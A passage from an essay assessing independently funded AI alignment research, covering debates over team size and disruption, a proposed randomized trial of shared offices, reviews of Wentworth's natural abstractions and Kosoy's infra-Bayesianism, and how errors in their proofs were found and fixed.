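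In the same preprint, however, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from several large government agencies. Wu and colleagues suggested that reviewers might be conservative, that applicants might write cautious proposals to please them, or that funding might tie a small team to its original plan. The LTFF tried to avoid the first two problems by backing proposals that excited a single manager. It also sometimes let grantees change their plans, which should reduce the third.

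In October 2026, Huang and Xie seriously challenged the main finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, arguing that the index penalizes long reference lists. The more works a paper cites, the more likely a later author is to cite one of them as well, which lowers the paper's score. Larger teams cite more works. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of single authors, then recalculated the index. Disruption now rose with team size. They got the same result with a new measure that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the scores.

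Lin, Yang and Wu replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), showing that the new measure gives positive scores to almost all important papers. Of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the original index, meaning that they developed existing work, but 106 of those 107 were disruptive on the new one. This is partly because a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can't produce a negative score, and most reference lists contain many little-cited works. Among papers with equally long reference lists, teams were still more likely than single authors to produce work that strongly developed earlier ideas.

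This is a good objection to the new measure, but it doesn't answer all of the criticism. Huang and Xie also found their reversal with the original index, after shortening the reference lists. Shortening the lists has its own weakness, because it removes the most references from the largest teams' papers and may delete the earlier work that later authors cite alongside those papers. The evidence from Lin and colleagues about papers with equal reference lists concerns work that develops earlier ideas, so it does not directly show that single authors write more of the highly disruptive papers.

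The two sides also disagree about timing. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, warned that counting citations for only five years can make large teams look more disruptive, because small teams' contributions may take a decade or more to succeed. Huang and Xie tried periods from two to thirty years, and after shortening the lists they found an advantage for large teams in all of them. If Lin and colleagues are right, it is too early to judge most of the solo work that the LTFF paid for. For now, it would be unwise to cite either side as proof of whether lone researchers are especially original.

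Even a settled answer would not apply well to isolated alignment researchers. The number of authors on a paper is a poor measure of isolation. A single author at a university may have lunch with six experts every day, while an independent researcher who sees no one may have three coauthors on another continent. The studies also include only published or patented work, so they leave out every project that stopped without a write-up. On the original figures, a published single-author paper is about six times as likely to be highly disruptive as a ten-author one. If ten-person teams were also six times as likely to get a project published, single authors would have no advantage per project.

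### An experiment that would settle it

A funder could test whether isolation causes these failures by running a randomized experiment. It would first choose the researchers it wanted to support and ask whether they would accept either of two arrangements. Half, picked at random, would work as independent researchers usually do, and the other half would get a desk in a shared office. Everyone would receive the same stipend for the same number of months. Random assignment would make the groups roughly similar in talent, experience and the difficulty of their problems, as well as in ways nobody had thought to measure.

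The funder would have to track everyone, even those who took a job or left the field, and compare people by the group it originally assigned them to. Otherwise the comparison would be skewed again as soon as the stronger researchers got job offers. A few months after the grants ended, experts who did not know who had worked where could check whether each project had a public write-up, whether its main claims were correct, and how long the researcher had continued after the evidence turned against the idea.

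A trial of shared offices would need many participants. Among the early LTFF grants whose results Nuño Sempere could judge, about 35% had fallen short. If a shared office reduced that to 20%, a trial would need about 138 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. At the LTFF's average of $42,000 per grant, 276 stipends would cost about $11.6 million, or a third of all the money the fund ever gave away. Detecting a much larger drop, from 50% to 25%, would take only about 58 people per group. Most of the money would pay for research that a funder might have supported anyway, so the extra cost would be the office space and the follow-up.

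Several funders could pool their grantees, or an office with more suitable applicants than desks could hold a lottery and follow the people who lost. A lottery among people already receiving grants would cost very little. Collecting enough cases would take some years, and the measured benefit would be smaller than the true one because some of the losers would find other places to work with colleagues. The result would still be better evidence than comparing people who chose an office with people who didn't.

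If people with a desk in the office did better, either company or criticism could be the reason. To separate the two, the funder could also randomly assign half of each group a weekly call with an experienced researcher. If people who worked at home with a weekly call did as well as people in the office, funders could use such calls to help researchers who, like Möhn, can't move to a research center.

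## Research agendas that few others can evaluate

A trial like that would need experts to judge the results, and for some research agendas hardly anyone is able to. People sometimes say such agendas have drifted, but they mean several different things by it.

Unfinished projects may mean that a researcher has moved away from the original proposal. *Contrapositive Natural Abstraction* set out a plan to start with an overly general version of one of John Wentworth's hypotheses and narrow it until it was true, but a note added later says its author's focus had "shifted substantially". Lucy Farnik and Logan Smith also moved away from what their grants described, and the LTFF later highlighted the work Smith did instead. Changing direction is often a sensible response to a project's findings.

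Other people who call an agenda hard to evaluate mean that it relies on ideas few of the researcher's colleagues know. This slows checking and makes the work harder for funders to judge, but it is common in mathematics, where only a handful of specialists may be able to referee a proof. The claims can still be definite, and someone who spends months learning the background can find out whether they are right.

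Making claims that nobody can test is a fault, because neither critics nor the researcher can discover a mistake. The fault takes time to identify, since a theory may need several years of work before anyone can test it, and an agenda with no experiments after two years may still be going well. It is more useful to ask whether the work is getting closer to a test, which requires a record of what the researcher expected and when. Wentworth has left an unusually full record of his expectations.

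### Wentworth's natural abstractions

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) hypothesizes that very different minds learning about the world will arrive at similar concepts, which he calls natural abstractions. "Tree" and "car" are plausible examples. He explains the idea with a box of gas. The molecules collide constantly, and every collision magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so information about individual molecules soon becomes useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box still help, and this is as true for a superintelligence or an alien as for a person. Wentworth hypothesizes that much of the world resembles the gas in this way. If he is right, an AI trained on real-world data should form many concepts that people would recognize, and researchers could look inside it for one that would make a good goal and point the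 system at it.

He described his first six months of testing the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, posted in September 2021. He had planned to simulate a physical system in detail and check whether a short summary of one part captured everything about it that was relevant to distant parts, and whether such summaries matched concepts people use. He had also planned to train a program in a simulated world with known abstractions and see whether it learned them.

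All of this required a way to calculate the summaries. The obvious method, listing every possible state, is infeasible because even 100 patches of wood with two states each would require more than a million trillion trillion entries. Wentworth had hoped to start with linear approximations and improve them by experiment. That failed because chaos shows up only in a system's large-scale behavior, and a linear approximation describes a small region.

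He went back to theory and arrived at what he called the Telephone Theorem. Roughly, as information travels further through a system, each piece either survives perfectly or eventually disappears. He had found the key condition two and a half months earlier and dropped it as a dead end. He now felt very close to his first big milestone, a program that could take in a detailed simulation and produce the system's natural abstractions.

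Wentworth had planned to reevaluate after six months, and unlike the former MIRI contractor, he did so on schedule and published what had gone wrong. Three months later, in *The Plan*, he gave himself a better than even chance of solving alignment in time, although his median estimate put human-level AI only 10 to 15 years away. He expected to have efficient algorithms to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, and hoped that engineers would then apply them to interpretability.

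At the end of 2022 he reported that he did not have the algorithms. He and another researcher had separately tried and failed to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world. A related calculation on an image-generating network had worked quite well, but he had not written up either experiment. He said that theory running ahead of schedule while practice lagged could be a warning that the theory was losing touch with reality, but he thought the gap was still too small to worry about.

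By then he had also changed his mind about the goal. He no longer assumed that an AI should learn human values directly, and wanted to find out which of several possible targets an AI could represent naturally. His daily work stayed the same because he was looking for problems that nearly every approach would have to solve, which *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) calls "robust bottlenecks". This strategy protects research from surprises, but it also makes the research harder to criticize, because if the same work is right for every goal, learning that one goal was mistaken gives no reason to change it.

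### The 2023 review

*Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's agenda by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, was published in March 2023. Lang worked on the review during what is now the MATS training program, and Wentworth met the reviewers, answered their questions and received an advance draft. One of the reviewers later explained that many newcomers to AI safety seemed excited about natural abstractions and had too rosy a picture of the progress so far. Wentworth had spread his ideas over many posts, each adding a small piece, so readers could easily confuse a theorem with a conjecture. The reviewers divided the hypothesis into nine claims so that readers could see which were obvious, which were daring and which were supported by any theorem.

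Jenner and colleagues worried most about the direction of Wentworth's natural abstractions agenda because it lacked major experiments. Wentworth had described the hypothesis as mainly a claim about the real world, and had developed the theory to test that claim. In April, September and December 2021, he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. Almost two years after he announced the project, and more than three years after he began working on natural abstractions, there had been no major test. Jenner and colleagues accepted that experiments sometimes need theory first, but they were unsure whether the agenda was much closer to an experiment than it had been at the start.

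They also thought Wentworth engaged too little with existing research, some of which bears directly on his hypothesis. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar internal features, which supports the hypothesis. But researchers had also found features that appeared in one network and not in another, and Chan and two colleagues had recently found that networks of the same design could learn different representations of the same mathematical task. Philosophers have long argued about whether some categories exist in nature or are only human conventions. The reviewers thought that discussing such work would add useful evidence and help specialists understand what was new in Wentworth's.

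Another gap was that the Telephone Theorem describes what happens at infinite distances, while most useful concepts apply at ordinary ones. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. The mathematics also did not describe how a mind represents an abstraction. Two minds could hold the same information in forms so different that neither could use the other's.

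The reviewers objected to how Wentworth was studying abstraction, but they considered the subject an important direction for alignment and thought it was good that someone was working on it. They described at least four plausible ways it could help.

Wentworth agreed with several of the criticisms. He had been working on finite distances for a couple of months, and representation had been his main concern for the past month. He was less apologetic about experiments. He ran them when they would help him find the right answer, and had done some simple checks on small networks the summer before, but he was not trying to produce an impressive, defensible proof. He thought academic incentives push people to make their work easier to defend than is good for finding the truth. He also found it hard to tell whether an experiment was measuring the right thing when it involved the details he had yet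 to figure out.

One reviewer partly agreed, and admitted adding things to past papers only to make the papers defensible. But the reviewer also warned about people who constantly think about important problems and never get a concrete result that anyone can use.

Wentworth's answer about priorities is harder for an outsider to accept. The reviewers were not convinced that a theory of abstraction had to come before other work on the foundations of agency. He replied that people would probably see why only after spending a lot of time on those problems and failing. He may be right, since experts in many fields know things they can't easily explain. But someone who was mistaken could sincerely say the same, and the people most likely to spend that time are those who already find the approach promising.

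One of the reviewers later stood by the criticisms but wondered how useful the review had been, because people seemed to discuss natural abstractions much less than before. Wentworth was writing less about them and had stopped mentoring at MATS, and much of the excitement had moved to other kinds of safety research. Some people might also have quietly become pessimistic. An agenda can lose most of the people able to judge it even if nobody has shown that it is wrong. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of the field, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full-time.

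### Wentworth's forecasts and results, 2021 to 2025

Because Wentworth writes an update almost every year, readers can compare what he expected with what he later reported.

| Date of forecast | What he expected | What he later reported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Very close to a program that extracts abstractions from a simulation | No general program by the end of 2022, and none in the 2025 update |
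| December 2021 | Efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate by mid-2022 | Not ready by the end of 2022 |
| December 2021 | A shared framework for alignment research in about five years | Had largely given up hope of this by the end of 2024 |
| Late 2023 | A quickly built image editor would work, or at least teach him something | It did not work well, and he learned little from it |

His main success over this period was the theory of natural latents. A natural latent is a summary that meets two conditions. Someone can work it out from any of several parts of a system, and once they know it, the parts give no further information about one another. The temperature of a gas is a rough example, because a thermometer in either half of the box gives nearly the same reading, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one half by studying the other. The conditions can hold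 approximately, and at the end of 2024 Wentworth wrote that natural latents had basically solved his earlier problems with approximation. By his own account, then, he had answered one of the reviewers' main objections. He was already working on this when the review came out, so he might have succeeded without the reviewers.

The image editor was his most serious attempt to put the theory into practice. In late 2023 and early 2024, he and his collaborator David Lorell spent three to four months looking for natural latents inside an image generator. They hoped these would match human concepts, so that a user could, for example, move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture. They took the easiest and crudest option at every step, expecting to get either a working editor or useful feedback. Afterward they considered the project a major mistake.

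The LTFF's January 2024 grant to Wentworth may have paid for some of this, and donors can at least read his own account of the failure. But the editor was a weak test of natural latents. Success would have been good evidence for the theory, but failure could mean either that the theory was wrong or that the editor was too crude, and Wentworth and Lorell could not tell which.

In the 2025 update, Wentworth called natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far. He was now mainly looking for the next one, a search he described as "wide open, very exploratory". The theory could identify which information matters over long distances but not how a mind would represent it, a gap he had already conceded in 2023. It also did not give the laws that connect high-level quantities, such as a gas's pressure and temperature. As a second line of work, he proposed training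 networks of different designs on real-world images or video and looking for similarities in what they had learned. This is close to the experiments he had planned in 2021 and to the interpretability research that the reviewers had recommended.

One reader commented that Wentworth did not seem to be making much progress compared with what he had said he needed. At the end of 2024, Wentworth had estimated that he and Lorell would have to become three to four times as productive to feel that they were basically on track. If they had ten years, their existing pace would get them there in 30 to 40. He thought ten years was reasonable only if people were overexcited about the latest reasoning models, in which case he also expected interest in AI to collapse within a year or so, which did not happen. If people were not overexcited, he estimated two to three years.

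The same reader thought Wentworth was trying to jump from a few examples to a completely general theory, and was treating very different things, such as a particular tree and the concept of a tree, as if they were alike. The reader admitted they had not followed the work in detail since summer 2024, and asked for any evidence that it would be useful. A second commenter agreed, and guessed that at least 10,000 existing contributions had advanced the understanding of concepts at least as much.

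The first reader strongly disagreed with that figure, and ranked Wentworth third for general philosophy of alignment, behind Eliezer Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The second commenter then conceded that the number might be closer to 1,000, and thought Wentworth was very likely among the ten people who had shown the best understanding of alignment. Both had studied his work enough to criticize it and broadly agreed on its flaws, but they still valued it very differently. A funder who asked only one of them would get a poor idea of how much informed opinion varies.

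### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for learners that are far simpler than the world around them. An ordinary Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses, and many of its performance guarantees hold only if the true hypothesis is on the list. No program can hold a complete description of a world that contains it, so in practice the truth will usually be missing. An infra-Bayesian learner uses sets of probability distributions and chooses the action whose worst expected result is best. Suppose someone knows only that the chance of rain is between 10% and 25%, and that carrying an umbrella means losing 2 points of comfort while getting soaked means losing 10. Leaving the umbrella at home could mean an expected loss of 2.5 points, so the person takes it. Someone sure that the chance was 15% would leave it, because the expected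 loss would be only 1.5 points. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be useful without describing the whole world exactly, as long as the truth is one of the possibilities it includes.

In January 2021, a few months before the LTFF reported its grant to him, Adam Shimi tried to make the theory easier to understand. His *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (Shimi, 2021) called the original posts "really dense" and said they took a textbook approach to advanced mathematics. He thought Kosoy and Appel were both very good at giving intuitions, and attributed the difficulty mostly to the theory's complexity. For example, a learner that updated each distribution separately on new evidence would lose track of which ones had predicted the evidence well, and might later make choices that contradict its own best plan. Each distribution therefore has to come with a weight and a record of how well the learner would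 have done if events had gone differently.

Although Kosoy and Appel answered all of Shimi's questions, he still had trouble with the most general version after going back and forth between about twenty Wikipedia pages. He left some proofs and results out of his simplified guide, partly because he wasn't sure he understood them all. He estimates that reading the guide in detail takes between two hours and a whole afternoon.

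By March 2022 Abram Demski was offering to pay someone to explain infra-Bayesianism better. Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, called the theory very promising but thought it had a communication problem. Several people he had talked to had "bounced off" the existing explanations, and he suspected nearly everyone did. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but still wasn't fluent enough to use the ideas confidently in his own research. He wanted someone who could master the mathematics, explain it again from the beginning, and help with a textbook and exercises.

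The replies suggest he was right about the problem. One reader had searched for videos about the mathematics, found none, and only then realized it was original research, not an established subject. A reader with a background in mathematics said it was unclear whether the theory was worth the time of anyone who didn't already know what it was about. Morgan Rogers, in a discussion among mathematicians titled *Infrabayesianism* (2022), mentioned the job and said AI safety had a few very advanced frameworks that only a small number of people could yet understand.

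Someone did take the job and produce explanations. In a separate discussion, a reader asked for a very simple explanation of the theory, and the person who replied doubted that writing one still made sense, because the foundations had changed so much. Explaining a theory that is still developing takes continuing work, so a one-off grant to write an introduction may pay for something that goes out of date.

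Kosoy has made it fairly easy to see what is new. In the comments on Demski's advertisement, she wrote that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule for updating in 1993. She said the main novelty was combining this kind of uncertainty with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Shimi reported that Kosoy and Appel learned of some earlier books on sets of probabilities only after finishing most of the research. They may have spent time rediscovering known ideas, but they told readers about the overlap once they knew of it.

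She also described limits she had found on how much reward a learner loses while it is learning, in a simple type of problem that learning theorists already study. A learning theorist with no interest in alignment could check a result like that, but checking the proofs would not settle whether it matters for alignment. As Shimi explained, the research assumes that guarantees of safety must come from a mathematical theory, and many alignment researchers doubt that useful results of this kind exist.

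The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) gave Kosoy $100,000 in its November 2020 round for her wider research program. Oliver Habryka wrote that he did not fully understand the program, so he relied mainly on strongly positive references from researchers at MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere. Almost all of them thought it was worth pursuing, though not all considered it the most promising direction in the field. Habryka also knew and valued some of her other research and her reviews of other people's work. He was more excited about this grant than any other in the round. The fund did not name Appel among that round's grantees.

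Relying on references is reasonable when an evaluator can't follow the mathematics. But Habryka still lacked a clear explanation of the main research when the fund renewed its support, so the fund was paying a second time for work it was not much better able to judge. Nobody outside the project seems to have published an assessment of infra-Bayesianism as thorough as the 2023 review of natural abstractions. Someone in a training program helped write that review, so a funder might be able to get a similar one quite cheaply.

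### Signs of depth and signs of drift

Someone who can't follow the technical work can still check whether a researcher makes dated predictions and returns to them. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a human brain, publishes a yearly review of his research. His 2025 review included plans for 2026, which readers can compare with what he reports next. Unlike a typical researcher on a short grant, he has a salaried position at a nonprofit, the Astera Institute, and has worked on the subject for years. Someone with a six-month stipend may have left the field before a first annual review is due.

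Wentworth does well by this standard, since most of what critics know about his missed targets comes from him. But a researcher can report every missed target honestly and still be on the wrong path, so it matters more whether the gaps Wentworth admits eventually close. He says he has dealt with approximation, but representation was still an open problem nearly three years after he agreed that it was missing. He also has yet to run an experiment that could seriously count against the hypothesis.

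Kosoy's agenda can be checked without forecasts, because her results in learning theory are definite enough for a competent reader to decide whether the proofs work. It is more worrying that Demski, who was enthusiastic, knew the field well and had studied the posts repeatedly, still couldn't use the theory in his own work. If people who have read the newer explanations start using it on their own problems, that will be good evidence that the earlier difficulty was mostly one of communication. The theory may be sound but not very useful if they understand it and still find nothing to apply it to.

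Shallow Review lists several other groups' research related to natural abstractions, including a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat and a paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues on whether different AI models come to represent the world in the same way. These groups evidently think the subject is worth studying and can study it with their own methods. That supports Wentworth's choice of subject, but not necessarily his theory of natural latents, because they could answer the same question without it.

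Both agendas make claims that could eventually be tested. Infra-Bayesianism looks more like depth than drift. It has definite results, but few people read them, and whether they matter is still disputed. The natural abstractions agenda is easier to explain but closer to drift, because the decisive experiments seemed near in 2021 and Wentworth was still looking for basic pieces of the theory in 2025. If other people could run a program like the one he described in September 2021 and check what it found, that would be strong evidence against this judgment, even if the program worked on only one modest physical system.

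## How errors are found and how long it takes

A proof is easier to check than a research agenda, because each step either follows from the previous ones or doesn't, but someone still has to check it. Outsiders have examined John Wentworth's mathematics more closely than most independent alignment research, and the public record includes who found each problem and when.

### Proof sketches in the 2023 review

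When Jenner and colleagues reviewed the natural abstractions agenda, they also tried to turn some of Wentworth's informal arguments into complete proofs. Two theorems held up, with only some technical conditions left to clarify. Lawrence Chan formalized the Telephone Theorem, which is about what information survives over long distances. Leon Lang formalized a generalized version of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. Roughly, this second theorem means that if a few numbers summarize a large system whose parts each interact directly with only a few others, then most of the system follows a convenient family of probability distributions that includes the bell curve. Both theorems had been public for about 18 months, with reasonably detailed proof sketches.

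Wentworth told the reviewers that his proof sketch for another result, a theorem about redundant information, was wrong and that the theorem might be wrong too. Information is redundant in this sense if someone could recover it from many different parts of a system. For example, any small patch of a turning gear reveals the gear's speed.

At the end of 2022, he had also mentioned a proof connecting abstractions to maximum-entropy distributions, which assume as little as possible beyond a few known facts, such as a gas's average energy. This would have made abstractions easier to calculate. He hoped to apply the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, but first he had to show that a system with few direct connections between its parts would still have few once its redundant information was known. His proof of that step was wrong, and by the time of the review about three months later, he put an 80%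 chance on the whole statement being false.

The reviewers found another problem by comparing one of Wentworth's claims with the theorems behind it. He had written that, for most physical systems, everything relevant far away could be summarized in far fewer dimensions than the system itself has. He considered this "basically proven" if his proofs held up, though he noted in the same passage that they didn't address the number of dimensions. Jenner and colleagues agreed that the universe has good summaries of this kind, but objected that the theorems left out the part that needed proving. Wentworth replied that he had been a bit overexcited. His intuitions from physics had led him to assume that only a few quantities would survive over long distances, and he now thought this was arguably not true in general.

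The reviewers learned about the two faulty proofs from Wentworth. Someone who had read only his posts could easily have gone on relying on the proofs.

Nate Soares had noticed about a year earlier that some of Wentworth's results applied only to infinite systems. He had questioned Wentworth at length, including on a journey they shared that took about 36 hours. He asked what the mathematics implied about ordinary objects such as windows, and objected that there are only finitely many of them. He planned a careful review but never finished it, and finally published rough notes in March 2023, the same month as the longer review. Critics also leave projects unfinished, and in this case most readers didn't see a useful objection for about a year.

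### Alice and Bob

Soares did finish one of his objections, which was to a 2019 post where Wentworth argued that many intelligent systems resemble a market more than a single agent. Wentworth used "agent" to mean something that ranks all possible outcomes on one scale. Nobody can drain money from such an agent, or from an efficient market, by leading it around a circle of trades. But Wentworth pointed out that a market can turn down a sure gain, which an agent would not do.

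Suppose a market consists of Alice and Bob, and either can veto a trade. Someone offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, so Alice refuses. In the next offer, Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1, so Bob refuses. If they had accepted both, each would have been $2 better off.

In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares (2023) argued that capable traders would find a way to get the money. If they knew both offers were coming, they would accept both. If only the first came, Bob could give Alice $2 of his $3, leaving each $1 ahead. If they could not pay each other, they could agree in advance to accept whichever offer came. With an even chance of gaining $3 or losing $1, each would expect to gain $1. Soares acknowledged that they would also need a shared idea of a fair split, which their preferences alone would not provide.

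Wentworth objected that this required payments outside the market. Soares replied that people who wanted the money would fight to set up such payments. Wentworth called this "something of an update" and retreated to a narrower claim. He said that the organs of a body do not negotiate side deals over energy, and that he still thought a market was a better description of most people than an agent. Soares agreed that many existing systems are bad at taking certain gains, but did not see why this mattered much for alignment. Soares wrote the dialogue from memory with examples of his own, but Wentworth said it did not importantly misrepresent him.

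Soares was impressed that Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation, which he considered rare. Soares had tried several times to explain the argument, and it got across only once he reduced it to a specific case. He thought much of the work of evaluating a technical claim was finding an example this small, and he had not seen anyone else do that with Wentworth's claims.

The written correction, *Why Not Subagents?* by Wentworth and David Lorell, came out four years after the original post and more than a year after the conversation with Soares. Neither Wentworth nor Soares had developed the argument in the meantime because it hadn't seemed like a priority. Wentworth became interested again when Elliott Thornley entered a contest with a proposal for making AI systems easier to shut down. The proposal relied on incomplete preferences, the kind a market has when its members disagree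 and it will not trade in either direction, so whether Wentworth had been right in 2019 now mattered to Thornley's research.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrated the correction with pizza. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth will therefore veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell will veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would do better if they agreed to give up their vetoes some of the time. With the right probabilities, they could get pepperoni more often, mushroom less often and anchovy as often as before. People who keep making contracts like this will eventually act as if they had one complete ranking.

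They concluded that safety proposals based on incomplete preferences would have to find a way around this argument. They also listed its weak points, including an assumption that both people expect the same offers. As in some of his earlier work, Wentworth hoped someone else would make the argument rigorous.

### A flaw in a 2025 proof

In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a theorem about natural latents, the summaries at the center of Wentworth's recent work. Some of these summaries involve chance. For example, a summary of two related measurements might report the first one if a coin lands heads and stay blank if it lands tails. A deterministic summary always gives the same answer for the same measurements, which makes it easier to reason about. The theorem's title was *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where "∃" means "there exists" and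 "stochastic" means involving chance. It says that if a summary of the first kind comes close to meeting the conditions for a natural latent, then so does some deterministic one:

Total error of the best deterministic summary ≤ *C* × total error of any summary involving chance

The errors measure how far each summary is from meeting the conditions exactly, and *C* is the same constant for every pair of measurements. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved the result with a *C* of 9, and they expected nearly all their next work on natural latents to depend on it. Two weeks later, when they announced a new paper, *Natural Latents*, they told readers that they had proved it.

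Wentworth and Lorell's proof depended on another result they had published that month, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen wanted experience with these proofs and had planned to try for a bounty on the theorem, as they recount in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, but Wentworth and Lorell published their proof just before they started. Harwood and Gillen decided to work through it, hoping to improve on it. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw, and they spent the next several days making sure it was real.

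Wentworth and Lorell had scaled the errors down until they were tiny, then used an approximation that works when two probability distributions are almost the same. But this scaling shrinks the probabilities along with the difference between them. If an event has a 1% chance under one distribution and a 4% chance under the other, dividing both by 1,000 makes the difference tiny but leaves the second chance four times the first. The approximation is reliable only when that ratio is close to one. Harwood and Gillen had an example in which the error grew more than tenfold, and another soon followed in which it could grow without limit.

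Wentworth and Lorell had nearly caught the error themselves. They had seen similar counterexamples in their own numerical tests but assumed they were rounding errors. Gillen and Harwood suspected the same at first, and one of them spent a full day looking for the fault in his code. This was reasonable, because the counterexamples involved extremely small probabilities, and the pair's software for precise arithmetic did turn out to have an occasional bug. Having a collaborator did not help Wentworth or Lorell catch the error, since both accepted the same explanation.

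They responded quickly, posting a series of public updates under the comment that reported the flaw. At first they weren't sure the flaw was fatal, but they later put the chance that it was a fundamental problem for a large part of their theory at more than 80%. By the end of October, about two weeks after learning of the flaw, Lorell had proved a similar result using a different measure of error, though he was not sure it was the right measure. Harwood and Gillen kept working on the original theorem. They never found a reliable case in which the best deterministic summary had more than about 1.82 times the error of the best one involving chance, so they thought the theorem was probably true, but they had no good leads on a general proof.

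In August 2026, Lorell posted a proof that a computer had checked step by step. The theorem was true after all, but with a *C* of 1,771. The flaw had taken about two months to find and another ten to repair.

The size of *C* matters because, for two yes-or-no measurements, a deterministic summary that is always blank already has an error of at most one bit. A *C* of 9 therefore gives new information whenever the original error is below about 0.11 bits, while a *C* of 1,771 does so only below about 0.0006 bits. Readers soon proved the theorem with a *C* of 698 and then 96, which raises the threshold to about 0.01 bits. One of them also showed that the true value is at least 1.948, so it may still be possible to lower *C* considerably.

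### Waiting for a mathematician

The delays in these cases range from two months to four years.

| Claim | Time until a public check or correction | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Markets are a better model than agents | About 4 years | A conversation with Soares, then a contest entry |
| Telephone and Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorems | About 18 months | A review by three researchers |
| Proof about maximum-entropy distributions | About 3 months | Wentworth told the same reviewers it was wrong |
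| Resampling result | About 2 months | Two researchers wanted practice with the proofs |

Wentworth has argued that some researchers should produce ideas and proof sketches while others formalize, test and explain them. In his post on redundant information, he said he would mostly ignore certain subtleties, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". Jenner and colleagues reported that no mathematician had. They agreed that this kind of collaboration can be great, citing the invention of the transistor, but said it works only if somebody is doing each job. Nobody had fully formalized even the two theorems with good proof sketches until they did. In their view, researchers generally shouldn't count on others to do this work until the field can ensure that it gets done.

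Wentworth's informality was partly deliberate. He thought that formalizing too early could mean writing careful proofs about the wrong thing. He expected to replace his results about infinite distances with results about finite ones, and tried to write sketches that would survive the change. One reviewer was very sympathetic, and said the review's appendix had advised people to work on the open conceptual problems before formalizing more. But most of Wentworth's writing had left the reviewer with the impression that much of the theoretical work was already done. Wentworth conceded that the reviewer's instincts might be better than his, because the finite case had turned out to be harder than he expected.

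Nobody had asked Harwood and Gillen to check Wentworth's proof, but they weren't quite the volunteers he was hoping for. A cash prize had drawn them to the problem, they were doing a project with the research group Dovetail, and ARIA, a British government agency, funded Harwood's part of the work. Wentworth and Lorell had also made the proof easy to attack by writing out each step and stating a specific limit, which a single counterexample could disprove. Jenner and colleagues had recommended such precision because a critic has to disprove every possible meaning of an ambiguous claim.

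Twenty hours of this kind of checking would cost a funder about 2% of a six-month full-time stipend, although spending another 20 hours on someone else's proof might reveal no errors.

Forum readers catch small mistakes without being paid. When Soares published the Alice and Bob example, a commenter noticed that one of the offers had Alice both gaining and losing money, and Soares needed at least two tries to fix it. Almost any reader can spot a slip like that in a minute, but finding a bad approximation in the middle of a long proof takes much more effort.

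These cases can't show how often independent researchers make mistakes. The reviewers chose Wentworth's agenda because it was attracting newcomers, and nobody seems to have checked a random sample of proofs by people working alone. University mathematicians also publish errors that journal referees miss, so a fair comparison would need a similar sample of their work. The comparison is also harder because Wentworth is open about his failed proofs, and a researcher who kept quiet about theirs would appear to make fewer mistakes.

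### A grant to turn forum posts into a paper

Journals and conferences can provide another kind of check, but somebody first has to turn a forum post into a paper that academics will review. The LTFF paid $40,000 for this when it funded Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid's work on steering language models. Zhang and colleagues wrote that academic criticism could make alignment research more rigorous and encourage more machine learning researchers to take it up. They also saw the grant as a test of whether outside writers could turn good posts into papers, which might give senior researchers many of the benefits of academic publication without taking much of their time. They worried most that better steering might make language models more commercially useful and speed up AI development.

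The grant very likely contributed to *Activation Addition*, by Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023). Both grantees co-wrote the paper, which presents the method named in the grant. The method requires no further training. It compares a model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts and adds the difference back into that activity while the model is writing. If one prompt is about weddings, for example, the model becomes more likely to mention them.

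The paper involved new research as well as rewriting. *ActAdd*, the LessWrong post announcing it, credits MacDiarmid with additional experiments. The new results made the team more confident that steering a model toward weddings mainly affected sentences about weddings and did not damage its other abilities. The team also found that the extra computing time became a smaller share of the total as models got larger. Gavin Leech joined as a technical writer, and his page on the paper records 190 hours of work, or nearly five full-time weeks.

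The authors later expanded the paper for ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. Leech's copy of that version has a new title, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, and mainly tests a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Leech lists the original as a preprint, so the grant may never have produced the conference publication it was meant to pay for. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which describes a similar method, passed peer review and was published at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. Alexander Turner was an author of both papers, so the line of research reached academics even if the LTFF's grant was not the reason.

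The new experiments were probably worth running whether or not the conference accepted the paper, because they tested claims from the original post. But the group was well connected. The title page lists only one of the seven authors as an independent researcher, while others give affiliations such as DeepMind and Anthropic. Someone working alone on a six-month stipend would find it much harder to spare 190 hours for writing or to find a collaborator like Leech.

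### AI systems as critics

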